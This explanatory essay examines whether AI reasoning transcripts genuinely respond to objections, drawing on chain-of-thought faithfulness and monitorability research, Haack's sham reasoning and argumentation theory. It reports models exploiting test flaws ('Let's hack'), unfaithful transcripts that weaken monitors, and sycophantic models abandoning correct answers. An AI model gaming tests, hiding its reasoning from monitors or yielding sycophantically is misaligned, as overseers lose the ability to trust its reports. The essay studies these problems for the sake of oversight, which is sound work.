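# Telling Genuine Inquiry from Simulated Engagement in AI Reasoning Transcripts

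## Reasoning transcripts and the question of whether they respond to anything

A reasoning transcript, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Much of this text has the form of an exchange with someone who disagrees, in which the model raises a doubt, weighs an alternative, answers a user's objection and settles on a conclusion. The interlocutor is whoever or whatever the reasoning should answer, and may be a user, another model or an objection that the model raises itself.

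Language models learn from vast amounts of human argument, so they can easily produce text that has the form of a response. A model may answer an objection with a polite rebuttal that it would have given to almost any other. Such text is simulated engagement. It looks like a response, but neither its content nor its conclusion depends on what the other party said. In genuine inquiry, the reasons considered can change the conclusion. The difference matters in practice because developers and outside testers now read transcripts to find out what AI systems are doing.

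### What a reasoning model writes

An ordinary language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on all the text before it. In 2022 researchers found that such models did better on mathematics and logic when prompted to work step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this at length without being asked. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024 and kept its transcripts private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose transcripts anyone could read.

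*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides R1's transcripts into stages. The model restates the problem, works out an interim answer, goes back over that answer one or more times and gives a final decision. One example problem gives the fibre needed for a robe as two bolts of blue and half that much white, and the model has to find the total. It reaches three bolts within a few lines. It then writes "Wait", rereads the phrase "half that much" and gets three again. It looks for another way to interpret the phrase and still gets three. It then raises the possibility that the phrase means half of the total, rejects it and expresses confidence in its answer.

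Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated reconsideration "rumination". In a less successful case, the model was asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them stay together. It found the correct answer, 720, early on, but after around twenty rounds of reconsideration it had also arrived at 240 and 480. The researchers doubt that the model's expressions of confidence reflect monitoring of its own progress, since it keeps reopening points it has just confirmed. A phrase like "is there another way to interpret this?" therefore doesn't show whether the question could have affected what followed.

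### How training shapes the text

DeepSeek has published an unusual amount about where R1's habits come from. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company first trained a version called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, and for nothing else. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a push on attempt *i* proportional to

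A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is that attempt's reward. Under this pressure the transcripts grew longer, accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

That history gives some reason to take the checking seriously, at least in mathematics, because it became more common during training that rewarded only right answers. Most objections in ordinary conversation have no known correct answer to check a reply against. For open-ended questions, R1 learned from a second model's score of how helpful the final response looked. A fluent stock rebuttal that would fit many different objections equally well might get a high score as easily as a real answer.

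R1's conversational style has another origin. R1-Zero's transcripts were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek hired annotators to rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, people checked the results, and R1 learned from these examples before its own reward training began. R1 more often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-AI says it chose this style because users find it more engaging, but warns that it may win "unwarranted trust". It also writes that the vivid patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", so a "hmm" in an R1 transcript is partly a product of editing. Other leading companies have disclosed much less about their training, so outsiders don't know how far the same holds for their models.

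### Why people read transcripts

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations, argues that the transcripts are still worth reading. The argument rests partly on the Transformer, the design used by nearly all of these models, which sends information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has already written, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the transcript, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks a model could do without the transcript, but it often writes out its reasoning anyway. Models have written "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in a test.

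In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read transcripts caught far more than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), describes using another language model to read the transcripts as common by now.

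They also find that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. One of the institute's tests, described in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about 6. As models solve harder problems this way, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

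Training can also make transcripts less reliable as evidence. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, other things being equal, not to train transcripts to "look nice", because the text could then become a less accurate account of what the model does. R1's training had already applied some pressure of this kind, because the harmlessness reward covered its reasoning as well as its answer.

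Users often see a summary of the reasoning rather than the raw transcript. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold raw transcripts, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools, lists the raw transcript among Anthropic's settings for paying developers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A reader would want to see such passages to judge whether an objection made a difference.

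### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning transcript "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a standard wording that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) borrow in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It is a relation between the text and the computation, so nobody can establish it from the text alone. Li and colleagues call a step faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps to cause the output.

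In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text favouring a particular answer to the prompt, and the models shifted towards that answer without mentioning the text's influence in their explanations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this result as the founding demonstration of the problem. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut transcripts short and asked for the answer early. They found that the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

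Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that transcripts resemble the words people mumble to jog their memory, whose content hardly matters. His laboratory replaced correct transcripts with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons "like a human would" and dismisses some of the critical findings as products of obsolete models. The experiments behind Kambhampati's view mostly used small or open models, and OpenAI does not publish its raw transcripts, so neither researcher can quite settle the question for the strongest systems.

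Alona Fyshe concludes in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) that nobody should use transcripts to ensure safety. Korbak and colleagues argue that an incomplete transcript can still reveal some misbehaviour, as long as nobody treats a transcript that shows none as proof that the model is behaving well. Their view seems to fit the evidence better, given how much reading the transcripts helped the monitors in OpenAI's tests.

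A transcript may be hard to judge even when it has a real connection to the model's computation. Li and colleagues had a model look for security flaws in code, then suppressed one direction in its internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated step mattered. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the transcript and the correct answer, graded the analyses with 42% accuracy, below the 53% they would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

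### One objection and three replies

Whether reasoning responds to anyone is a separate question from faithfulness, which concerns a model and its own answer. An invented example helps keep the difference in mind.

A town asks a language model what to do about a dangerous junction. The model recommends a roundabout, because crashes fell by 30% after a neighbouring town built a similar one. A user objects that the neighbouring town cut the speed limit in the same year. Here are three ways the model might respond.

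- **Reply A.** The model looks at junctions in the neighbouring town that had only the speed cut, finds that crashes fell there by 20%, and lowers its claim for the roundabout to about 10 percentage points.
- **Reply B.** The model writes that correlation is not causation, calls the concern valid and keeps its recommendation.
- **Reply C.** The model mentions that the speed limit also changed, and then repeats that roundabouts of this kind reduce crashes by 30%.

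Reply B would fit an objection about a mild winter, a new bypass or a change in how the police record crashes. Reply C is harder to catch. It mentions the user's subject, so a search for matching words would pass it, but it leaves the figure that the objection put in doubt unchanged. In Reply A, the model looks at a particular set of junctions because of the objection and changes a particular number because of what it finds there.

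Keeping the recommendation is not a fault in itself. A fall of 10 percentage points may be ample reason to build a roundabout, so the model could still advise one after Reply A. Reply A can also be open to criticism. Subtracting 20 from 30 is rough, because if the effects of the two measures multiply, crashes went from 80% of their old level to 70%, a further fall of 12.5%. The question is whether the objection affected what the model wrote or concluded, and whether a different objection would have had a different effect. Someone who sees only one reply cannot observe this directly and has to look for markers, which are features of the text, the exchange or the model's internal state that count as evidence one way or the other.

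The same question arises when the objector is another model. In peer debate, several models exchange arguments to improve a shared answer. In debate before a judge, two models argue opposite sides so that a human or a weaker model can decide which side is right.

### Correct, faithful, responsive

A reply is correct if its claims and its conclusion are true. It is faithful if its transcript reflects what produced the reply. It is responsive if its content or conclusion depends on what the interlocutor said. People tend to confuse these properties because a good human answer usually has all three.

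A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, although correctness is the most tempting proxy for the other qualities. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error in the reasoning, though that count is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The researchers also took solutions with wrong answers and told seven monitoring models that those answers were known to be correct. The share of these faulty solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the reasoning was unchanged. A monitor that already favours the roundabout may be just as lenient with Reply B.

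An answer can also depend on its transcript and still be wrong. Lanham and colleagues changed one figure in a worked percentage problem from 24% to 20%. The model continued from the altered line, computed 6% instead of the correct 7.2%, and picked a wrong option.

The roundabout can supply a case of each property without the other two, again with invented details.

Suppose a roundabout really is the right choice, and the model sends Reply B. The model chose a roundabout because the user's opening message mentioned that the council liked the idea, but the transcript never mentions the council. Everything in the reply is true, but it is unfaithful, and the model would have answered any other objection in the same words.

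Now suppose the model writes in its transcript that a design manual prescribes roundabouts for junctions of this size, so the recommendation stands whatever happened to the speed limit. The transcript is faithful, because this reasoning did determine the model's answer and the objection played no part. But the manual's rule covers only larger junctions, and a roundabout here would be a mistake.

Finally, suppose the mention of a speed limit leads the model to a half-remembered figure from another country, where lower limits cut crashes by 5%, and the model reduces its claim from 30 to 25 percentage points. The reply does respond to the objection, because an objection about the weather would have led the model to a different figure. But the reduction is much too small, and the transcript describes a careful comparison of local junctions that the model never made.

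## Genuine, sham and fake inquiry, and whether the distinction fits a machine

Around 1896, the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce contrasted genuine inquiry with "sham reasoning", in which a person makes a case for a conclusion chosen beforehand. In a passage reproduced in Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry*, the philosopher Susan Haack describes the sham reasoner's commitment as already "evidence- and argument-proof". Such a person may read widely and answer every critic, but nothing they learn can change their conclusion.

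Peirce expected sham reasoning to harm others besides those who practised it. According to Haack (1995), he predicted that where it becomes common, people come "to look on reasoning as mainly decorative" and lose their conceptions of truth and of reasoning. People who have seen enough arguments made after a decision stop expecting arguments to affect decisions. Researchers who analyse transcripts now also use "decorative" for steps that have no effect on a model's answer.

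### Fake reasoning and bullshit

In a 1997 essay in Partisan Review, Haack describes a second kind of pseudo-inquirer, the fake reasoner, who argues for a conclusion to get ahead and doesn't care whether it is true. The sham reasoner, by contrast, cares about a particular conclusion and won't give it up. A scientist who defends a beloved theory against every challenge may be a sham reasoner, while a consultant who would have written the opposite report for a different client is a fake one. The genuine inquirer wants the truth, whatever it turns out to be.

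Haack expects genuine, sham and fake reasoners to behave differently. Sham reasoners, and to a lesser extent fake ones, avoid looking closely at contrary evidence, play down its importance or explain it away. Fake reasoners are the most prone to obscurity. A genuine inquirer looks for evidence on all sides, admits where the argument is weakest and will accept that somebody else found the answer first. But Haack doesn't define the three by their behaviour. She writes that the difference "is in the motive", and grants that sham and fake reasoners sometimes reach the truth with good arguments, because devotion to a cause or desire for a reputation can make people work hard.

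The fake reasoner resembles the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", which Haack (1996) cites in *Preposterism and Its Consequences*. Frankfurt's bullshitter says whatever serves the occasion without regard for the truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A fake reasoner's indifference to the truth is harder to spot than a bullshitter's because the fake reasoner builds a case with evidence and inferences, while bullshit needn't contain any argument.

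Several writers have applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to the false statements that language models produce. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, point out that even bullshitting involves some intent, such as steering a conversation towards a certain outcome. If a model intends nothing, the term doesn't apply to it.

### Sincere and insincere arguing

Whether speakers believe their own arguments is a separate matter from whether they are open to changing their minds. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, start from a theory by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who treat arguing as something a person does by speaking, as promising is. On that theory, someone who argues for a standpoint must believe that

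- the standpoint is acceptable,
- the premises are acceptable, and
- the premises justify the standpoint.

Dalla Rosa and Mancini relax this. A person who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has still promised, and they think a person who argues without believing the argument has still argued. To argue, a speaker only has to take responsibility for believing the three things on the list. A speaker's commitments are the statements the speaker has put forward and must defend or openly retract. They consider the arguing insincere if there is at least one commitment the speaker doesn't believe, even if the speaker is only undecided about it.

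One of their examples is Sara, who has a good argument for a claim and a stronger argument against it. She shows Michael only the first, and he is convinced. Sara believes her premises and believes they support the claim, but she rejects the claim, so she argues insincerely.

The distinction between sincere and insincere argument doesn't exactly match Haack's division. Sham reasoners may believe what they say and so argue sincerely, which means that sincerity doesn't guarantee genuine inquiry. Fake reasoners usually argue insincerely, because people who don't care whether a claim is true have seldom convinced themselves that it is.

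Dalla Rosa and Mancini also describe a use of argument that comes close to Haack's ideal. They call it cooperative inquiry, and it requires participants to be open about what they do and don't believe. In their example, two mathematicians, Mary and Bob, are trying to find out whether a conjecture is true. Mary shows Bob a possible proof and tells him she is not entirely convinced that it works. She wants to learn the answer with him more than she wants to win him over.

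Many users would like this kind of partnership with a reasoning model. Mary's remark helps Bob because it tells him where she stands. The same remark from a model might be a habit of style, like the "hmm" that DeepSeek's annotators helped to put into R1's transcripts. But a transcript can sometimes expose something like Sara's trick. If a model writes an argument against its recommendation, calls the argument decisive, and then leaves it out of the reply, a reader with both texts can see the mismatch without having to decide whether the model believes anything.

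### The objection from missing motives

Haack's definitions depend on what the reasoner wants, while Dalla Rosa and Mancini's depend on what the speaker believes. Both are therefore open to an objection. Here is the version for Haack's division.

1. Whether reasoning is genuine, sham or fake depends on the reasoner's motive.
2. Only something that wants or cares about things can have a motive.
3. A language model doesn't want or care about anything.
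4. So a language model's reasoning is never genuine, sham or fake.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, firmly defends the third. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AIs have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations" and, in the next sentence, that they accomplish goals set by humans. A system that keeps working towards a goal despite obstacles has at least part of what a motive provides, even if it feels nothing.

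The rewards used in training don't establish a model's motive, because they are facts about how the model came to be. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers in mathematics, which looks a little like a love of truth, and for a high helpfulness score on open questions, which looks more like a wish to please. But a model that earned its rewards for correct answers by learning a shortcut may keep using that shortcut where it leads to wrong answers.

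The first premise is easier to give up. People can't observe each other's motives either, and generally judge them by how a person handles unwelcome evidence. The sham reasoner's commitment is, in Haack's phrase, proof against evidence and argument, which means that contrary evidence would not change it. That description can also apply to things that have no single mind. Haack mentions that people put scare quotes around the "Official Inquiry" a government sets up. They suspect that no testimony could have changed its findings, and they don't need a theory of the commission's motives to suspect this.

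### Whether the text is reasoning at all

A more radical objection is that a transcript isn't reasoning at all. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop describing "intermediate tokens", their neutral name for the text of a transcript, as thinking. They object because the question and the transcript together often don't lead logically to the answer, not because the text differs from human thought.

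Pages of R1's prose are hard to check for validity, so the group trained models on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a record of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find the path. The models learned to write such records, and a program could check every one because A* follows strict rules. Valid records were only loosely correlated with correct paths.

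Kambhampati's finding that wrong transcripts did not reduce performance came from further models, which the group trained on swapped records, pairing each maze with the steps for a different maze. Accuracy rose in some cases and dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Extra training that rewarded correct paths, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1, made these models even more accurate but left their records almost as invalid as before. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from fitting a consistent pattern, regardless of what it means.

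They offer a tentative account of what the text might be doing. Let *T* be a task, and let *PA* be some text added to it. The addition helps if

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)),

where LLM(x) is what the model writes after reading x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves the task. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task when it has the extra text in front of it. Training could teach a model to write useful additions for itself, and nothing in the inequality requires them to make sense to a person.

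People do tend to find them convincing, however. In another of the group's studies, participants saw answers they couldn't check. Those who also saw the transcript, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong.

All this is good evidence that a transcript can be idle, but weaker evidence that transcripts usually are. The maze models learned one narrow task, and the group's related work on question answering used open models fine-tuned for that task. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended heavily on the written steps in some subjects and hardly at all in others. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that a passage may sometimes read as correct reasoning, but they think this may be an accident and that users shouldn't rely on it.

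The swapped mazes also bear on inquiry. A model trained on them wrote steps unrelated to the maze in front of it, yet usually found a path that fitted that maze. If the walls had been in different places, it would have needed a different path to be right, so its answer depended on the maze even though its steps did not. Similarly, a user's objection is part of the task *T*, and the model's reply may depend on that objection even if everything the model writes before the reply is just a helpful addition.

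Kempt and Lavie take nearly the opposite view of the word "reasoning". They define it as the ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model writes steps that imitate a person thinking aloud, reads them back, notices errors and tries again, which lets it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Kempt and Lavie observe that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults use many rules they couldn't justify. They grant that the result is brittle, with little common sense to stop one wrong step from spoiling everything after it. They also mention work in which a model did just as well when meaningless filler replaced the written steps, which seems to count against the idea that imitating the steps is what solves the problem.

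The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A process can solve problems, and so count as reasoning for Kempt and Lavie, even if the text it produces describes that process poorly. Their proposal also wouldn't settle whether a model is answering anyone, since even the stock rebuttal in the roundabout example may have come from reasoning in their sense.

### A functional version

The distinction doesn't have to refer to motives if it is defined by how reasons affect the conclusion. Reasoning is then genuine to the extent that different reasons would have changed the conclusion. A sham reasoner would reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence, and a fake reasoner would change its conclusion only if the rewards changed. A sycophantic model is close to a fake reasoner because its conclusion depends on what view the user holds or presses, rather than on the user's reasons.

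Sycophancy also shows that the bare definition is too broad, since a model that gives in to every objection changes its conclusion constantly. The definition should also require that the changes match how strong the reasons are. Evidence about the neighbouring town's speed limit should affect what a model says about the roundabout, but the objector's job title or tone generally should not. "Conclusion" must also include the strength of the claim, because in Reply A the model could keep its recommendation and lower only the expected benefit.

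The functional version of the distinction leaves out motive, which makes it less useful for predicting what a reasoner will do in new situations. Imagine an analyst who cares only about money, in a job that pays for accurate forecasts. Haack would call the analyst a fake reasoner. On the functional version the analyst's work is genuine, because better evidence would lead to a different forecast. But if the employer started paying for cheerful forecasts instead, the analyst would start producing those, while someone who loved truth would presumably carry on as before. Knowing the analyst's motive lets an observer predict this. A record of responding well to reasons supports such predictions only where the new situation resembles the old ones. This limitation is the main reason to claim only that reasoning is genuine to some extent and about some range of questions.

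### Three hard cases

A lawyer is defending a company accused of polluting a river. When the other side produces a water sample, the lawyer questions how the laboratory stored it, and when a witness describes a tanker by the bank, the lawyer asks how dark it was. These replies depend closely on the evidence, but the lawyer would have denied liability whatever the evidence was.

On the functional version, the lawyer's argument in court isn't genuine inquiry into whether the company is liable. It isn't simulated engagement either, because each reply depends on what the other side said. Nor does it seem fair to call it a sham, since everyone in the courtroom knows the lawyer's role and leaves the inquiry to the judge. If the lawyer privately doubts the client, then on Dalla Rosa and Mancini's account, whether the lawyer is insincere depends on whether speaking in court means taking responsibility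 for believing the case, and by convention it arguably doesn't. But when the same lawyer privately advises the company on whether to settle, the lawyer should let the evidence decide. The term "genuine inquiry" therefore applies to a piece of work rather than to a person. A model told to argue one side is in the lawyer's position, and its refusal to change sides is no evidence of how it reasons elsewhere.

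The second case is a person who rightly doesn't change her mind. Someone tells a statistician that a fair coin has come up heads five times in a row, so tails must be due. She isn't persuaded, because past flips don't affect the next one. From this exchange alone, an onlooker couldn't distinguish her from someone whom nothing would persuade. The difference would show if both were shown that the coin had heads on both sides, because only she would change her forecast.

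This is harder in mathematics. No good argument exists for the claim that 7 is even, so no argument should persuade her, and even if she rejects every bad one, she may just be stubborn. One way to tell is to vary the claim as well as the argument. If she accepts a valid proof of one surprising result and finds the error in a faulty proof of another, she is responding to the proofs.

The third case is a model that gets the right answer by recall. In a puzzle explained on many web pages, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. But if the host doesn't know where the car is, and happens to reveal a goat by opening one of the other two doors at random, switching wins only half the time. This is because such a host would expose the car in a third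 of all games, and a switcher would otherwise have won those games. A model that has only stored the answer to the original puzzle will say two thirds in both versions.

Remembering an answer is fine, and people do it constantly. A remembered answer also depends indirectly on reasons, since the web pages would contain a different answer if the mathematics had come out differently. But those reasons had their effect during training, and only the reasons in the present exchange bear on whether a model is responding to someone now.

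Researchers disagree about how much of what models do is recall. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he suspects models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models solving visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts. But in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and it can't have remembered a solution that nobody had found. Kambhampati's idea allows for this, since he thinks models combine familiar steps into new results. An idea that broad, though, is hard to distinguish from an ordinary description of how mathematicians combine known techniques. Whichever description is right, changing the puzzle and checking whether the answer changes correctly is informative.

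### The facsimile problem

Recall is harder to detect in ethics because there is often no calculation to check an answer against. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The "facsimile problem" is their name for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without genuine understanding. A correct verdict about a dilemma shows performance but may not be evidence of competence.

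Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that models have in effect memorised the moral test questions written for people, along with what experts have said about them. The team therefore wants adversarial questions that are new to every model. It also wants tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is normally wrong but normally fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model would change its verdict for the party and ignore the day. Some models handle irrelevant details badly, and have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply.

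May counts responding to the relevant reasons as essential to competence, which is very close to the functional version of genuine reasoning. The paper's word "understanding" implies more than that. A model could pass every test of whether it responds to relevant reasons, and philosophers could still disagree about whether it understood anything. But the test results would probably matter more than that disagreement to someone deciding how far to trust the model's advice.

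The evidence so far is mixed. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues complain that existing evaluations rely too heavily on prepackaged moral scenarios. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from an Australian research group, reports that models beat people without training in ethics on standard scenarios, but that several models did worse than people on new scenarios that hid the important facts among irrelevant detail. By contrast, Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to try their own dilemmas on one of the best models. A private dilemma rules out an answer memorised word for word, but the model might still give the same advice to anyone with a roughly similar problem. To check, the doubter would have to change the fact that matters most and ask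 again.

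## What argumentation theory requires of a reply

A reader can't tell from a single exchange whether different reasons would have changed a model's conclusion, but can check whether a reply meets the obligations people take on when they join an argument. In argumentation theory, philosophers and linguists study how people argue in ordinary life and try to spell out these obligations, which depend on the purpose of the conversation.

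### Types of dialogue

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Informal Logic*, distinguishes six types of dialogue.

| Type | Starting point | What each party wants | Purpose of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | To persuade the other party | To resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove a hypothesis |
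| Negotiation | Conflicting interests | To get what they most want | To reach a settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | A lack of information | To get or give information | To exchange information |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | To choose the best course of action |
| Eristic | Personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | To reveal what lies behind the conflict |

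The roundabout conversation begins as a deliberation, because the town has to decide what to do about its junction. The objection about the speed limit then starts a persuasion dialogue about what caused the 30% fall in crashes. Mixtures like this are normal. Macagno (2022) observes in *Argumentation Profiles* that real speakers pursue several goals at once and often disagree about which type of dialogue they are in, so he prefers to apply the types to single moves.

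Walton's sense of "inquiry" is narrower than "genuine inquiry". His example is an official investigation of an air crash, in which the participants build only on established facts and don't expect to take anything back. Genuine inquiry requires that reasons can change the conclusion, and it can take place within a persuasion dialogue, whose goal is to change someone's mind.

In a persuasion dialogue, each party must argue from premises the other accepts, and must give honest and helpful answers so that the other can do the same. Some philosophers think this demands too much. Scott Aikin and Lucy Alsip Vollbrecht, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), describe a dispute over whether arguers owe their audience reasons the audience can recognise as good, or simply good reasons. A creationist may not follow a biologist's evidence for evolution, but that doesn't weaken the evidence.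 Both camps would find fault with Reply B, because it gives the user no reason to keep the recommendation.

In eristic dialogue (from the Greek *eris*, strife), each party tries to defeat the other. Walton's standard example is the personal quarrel. A formal debate is more orderly, but Walton points out that a debater wins by impressing an audience or a referee. An argument that only looks reasonable may impress them as much as a reasonable one.

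### Shifts from one type to another

Some bad arguments would be acceptable in a different type of dialogue. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) gives the example of a threat, which can be a legitimate tactic in a negotiation but is no reason to believe anything in a persuasion dialogue. Such arguments are dangerous when one party changes the type of dialogue and the other doesn't notice.

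Walton also describes a 1989 Canadian parliamentary debate about a planned sales tax. John Turner, the leader of the opposition, asked why the finance minister didn't tax all the lies the minister's party had told in the last election, since that would make the deficit disappear overnight. The minister answered that he had heard abuse and no question. Turner's remark was presented as a contribution to the debate, but it was a move in a quarrel and invited an insult in return.

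Shifts can also improve a conversation. Divorcing parents bargaining over custody may start to discuss which of them can look after the children better, and Walton considers this shift constructive.

A language model might shift into negotiation without any hostility. Suppose the user repeats the speed-limit objection more insistently, and the model lowers its estimate from 30% to 20% as a compromise. That would be normal in a negotiation, where people trade concessions for gains elsewhere. But the user asked about causes, and the model has found no new reason to think 20% is right.

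### Running the three replies through a commitment store

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a record, called a commitment store, of what each party to a dialogue has accepted. According to *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008), a store may contain contradictions, and Hamblin's players can make five moves. A player can state something, withdraw commitment to it, ask whether it is true, ask why it is true, or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction.

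According to Walton, a commitment is something other people work out from what a speaker says and does, not a state of mind. This makes the method convenient for language models, because applying it doesn't require settling whether a model believes anything.

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, summarises and extends a theory that he and Walton published in 1995. He separates assertions, which a speaker must defend if asked, from mere concessions, which a speaker only allows the other side to use. He also counts an unstated premise as asserted if the speaker's argument needs it. Before the user objects, the model's store therefore contains three assertions:

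- **P:** The town should build a roundabout.
- **Q:** Crashes fell by 30% after the neighbouring town built one.
- **R:** The roundabout caused that fall.

The model never wrote R, but Q supports P only if R is assumed. The user now asserts **U**, that the neighbouring town cut its speed limit in the same year, and in effect asks, "Why R?" The model has to defend R or withdraw it.

| | What the model adds | What it retracts | What it leaves unanswered |
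|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | U; crashes fell by 20% where only the speed limit changed; the roundabout accounts for about 10 percentage points | R | Nothing the user has asked so far |
| Reply B | Correlation is not causation; the concern is valid | Nothing openly | "Why R?" |
| Reply C | U; roundabouts of this kind reduce crashes by 30% | Nothing | "Why R?" |

Under Krabbe's rules, a speaker who withdraws a premise also gives up the whole argument that depended on it, though not necessarily the conclusion. When the model withdraws R in Reply A, it therefore gives up its first argument for the roundabout, and P now rests on a new argument with a smaller benefit. The user could also question the new argument by asking whether the two groups of junctions were alike, or why the model subtracted one percentage from the other.

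Reply B is ambiguous. If "valid" means that the objection succeeds, the model has withdrawn R and has no argument left for P. If it means only that the objection is worth raising, the model is still committed to R and must defend it. The user could force a choice by asking, "Do you still say the roundabout caused the 30% fall?"

In Reply C, the model accepts U and then repeats R in a more general form. Both can be true if the lower speed limit had no effect, but the model would have to argue for that. Instead it uses the disputed claim, which the user never accepted, as a premise. Walton calls this begging the question.

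A model could also keep R by defending it. If crashes had not fallen at junctions where only the speed limit changed, the model could cite this evidence and keep the figure of 30%. That would answer the objection without removing anything from the model's store.

### Endless hedging and never retracting

Walton and Krabbe wanted rules that let people change their minds but not escape every argument. In Hamblin's original game, as Walton notes, a player could answer every question with "No commitment", leaving the other player no premise to argue from. Krabbe writes that if participants could freely take back what they had conceded, concessions would become "practically meaningless". But someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with strong arguments, is hardly reasonable either. A dispute can end only when one party gives up a claim or the other gives up a doubt.

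Their solution is to allow retraction but attach consequences to it. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says the fine skating weather will last because, according to John, the almanac predicts it. Olga seems to accept this. When Peter asks whether she now agrees about the weather, she says it depends and asks whether the almanac really predicted that. She may reject the conclusion, but then she must also stop accepting at least one premise. If she has used that premise in an argument of her own, she can no longer rely on that argument either.

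Tracking commitments in this way can also expose empty hedging by a model. If the model qualifies every point with "may" or "some would argue", it adds very little to its commitment store, so the user has almost nothing to challenge. A specific qualification, such as "About 10 percentage points, if the junctions are comparable", still commits the model to an estimate and shows the user what would undermine it.

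Commitment stores are much worse at detecting sycophancy, because they record that a model gave up a claim but not whether it had a good reason to. In another of Krabbe's examples, Peter says the fine skating weather will last, Olga asks why, and Peter immediately answers that maybe it won't. Krabbe accepts this as a successful discussion, because someone who withdraws an assertion is giving in and doesn't have to explain why. A model that abandons a correct answer at the first sign of displeasure would also be following the rules.

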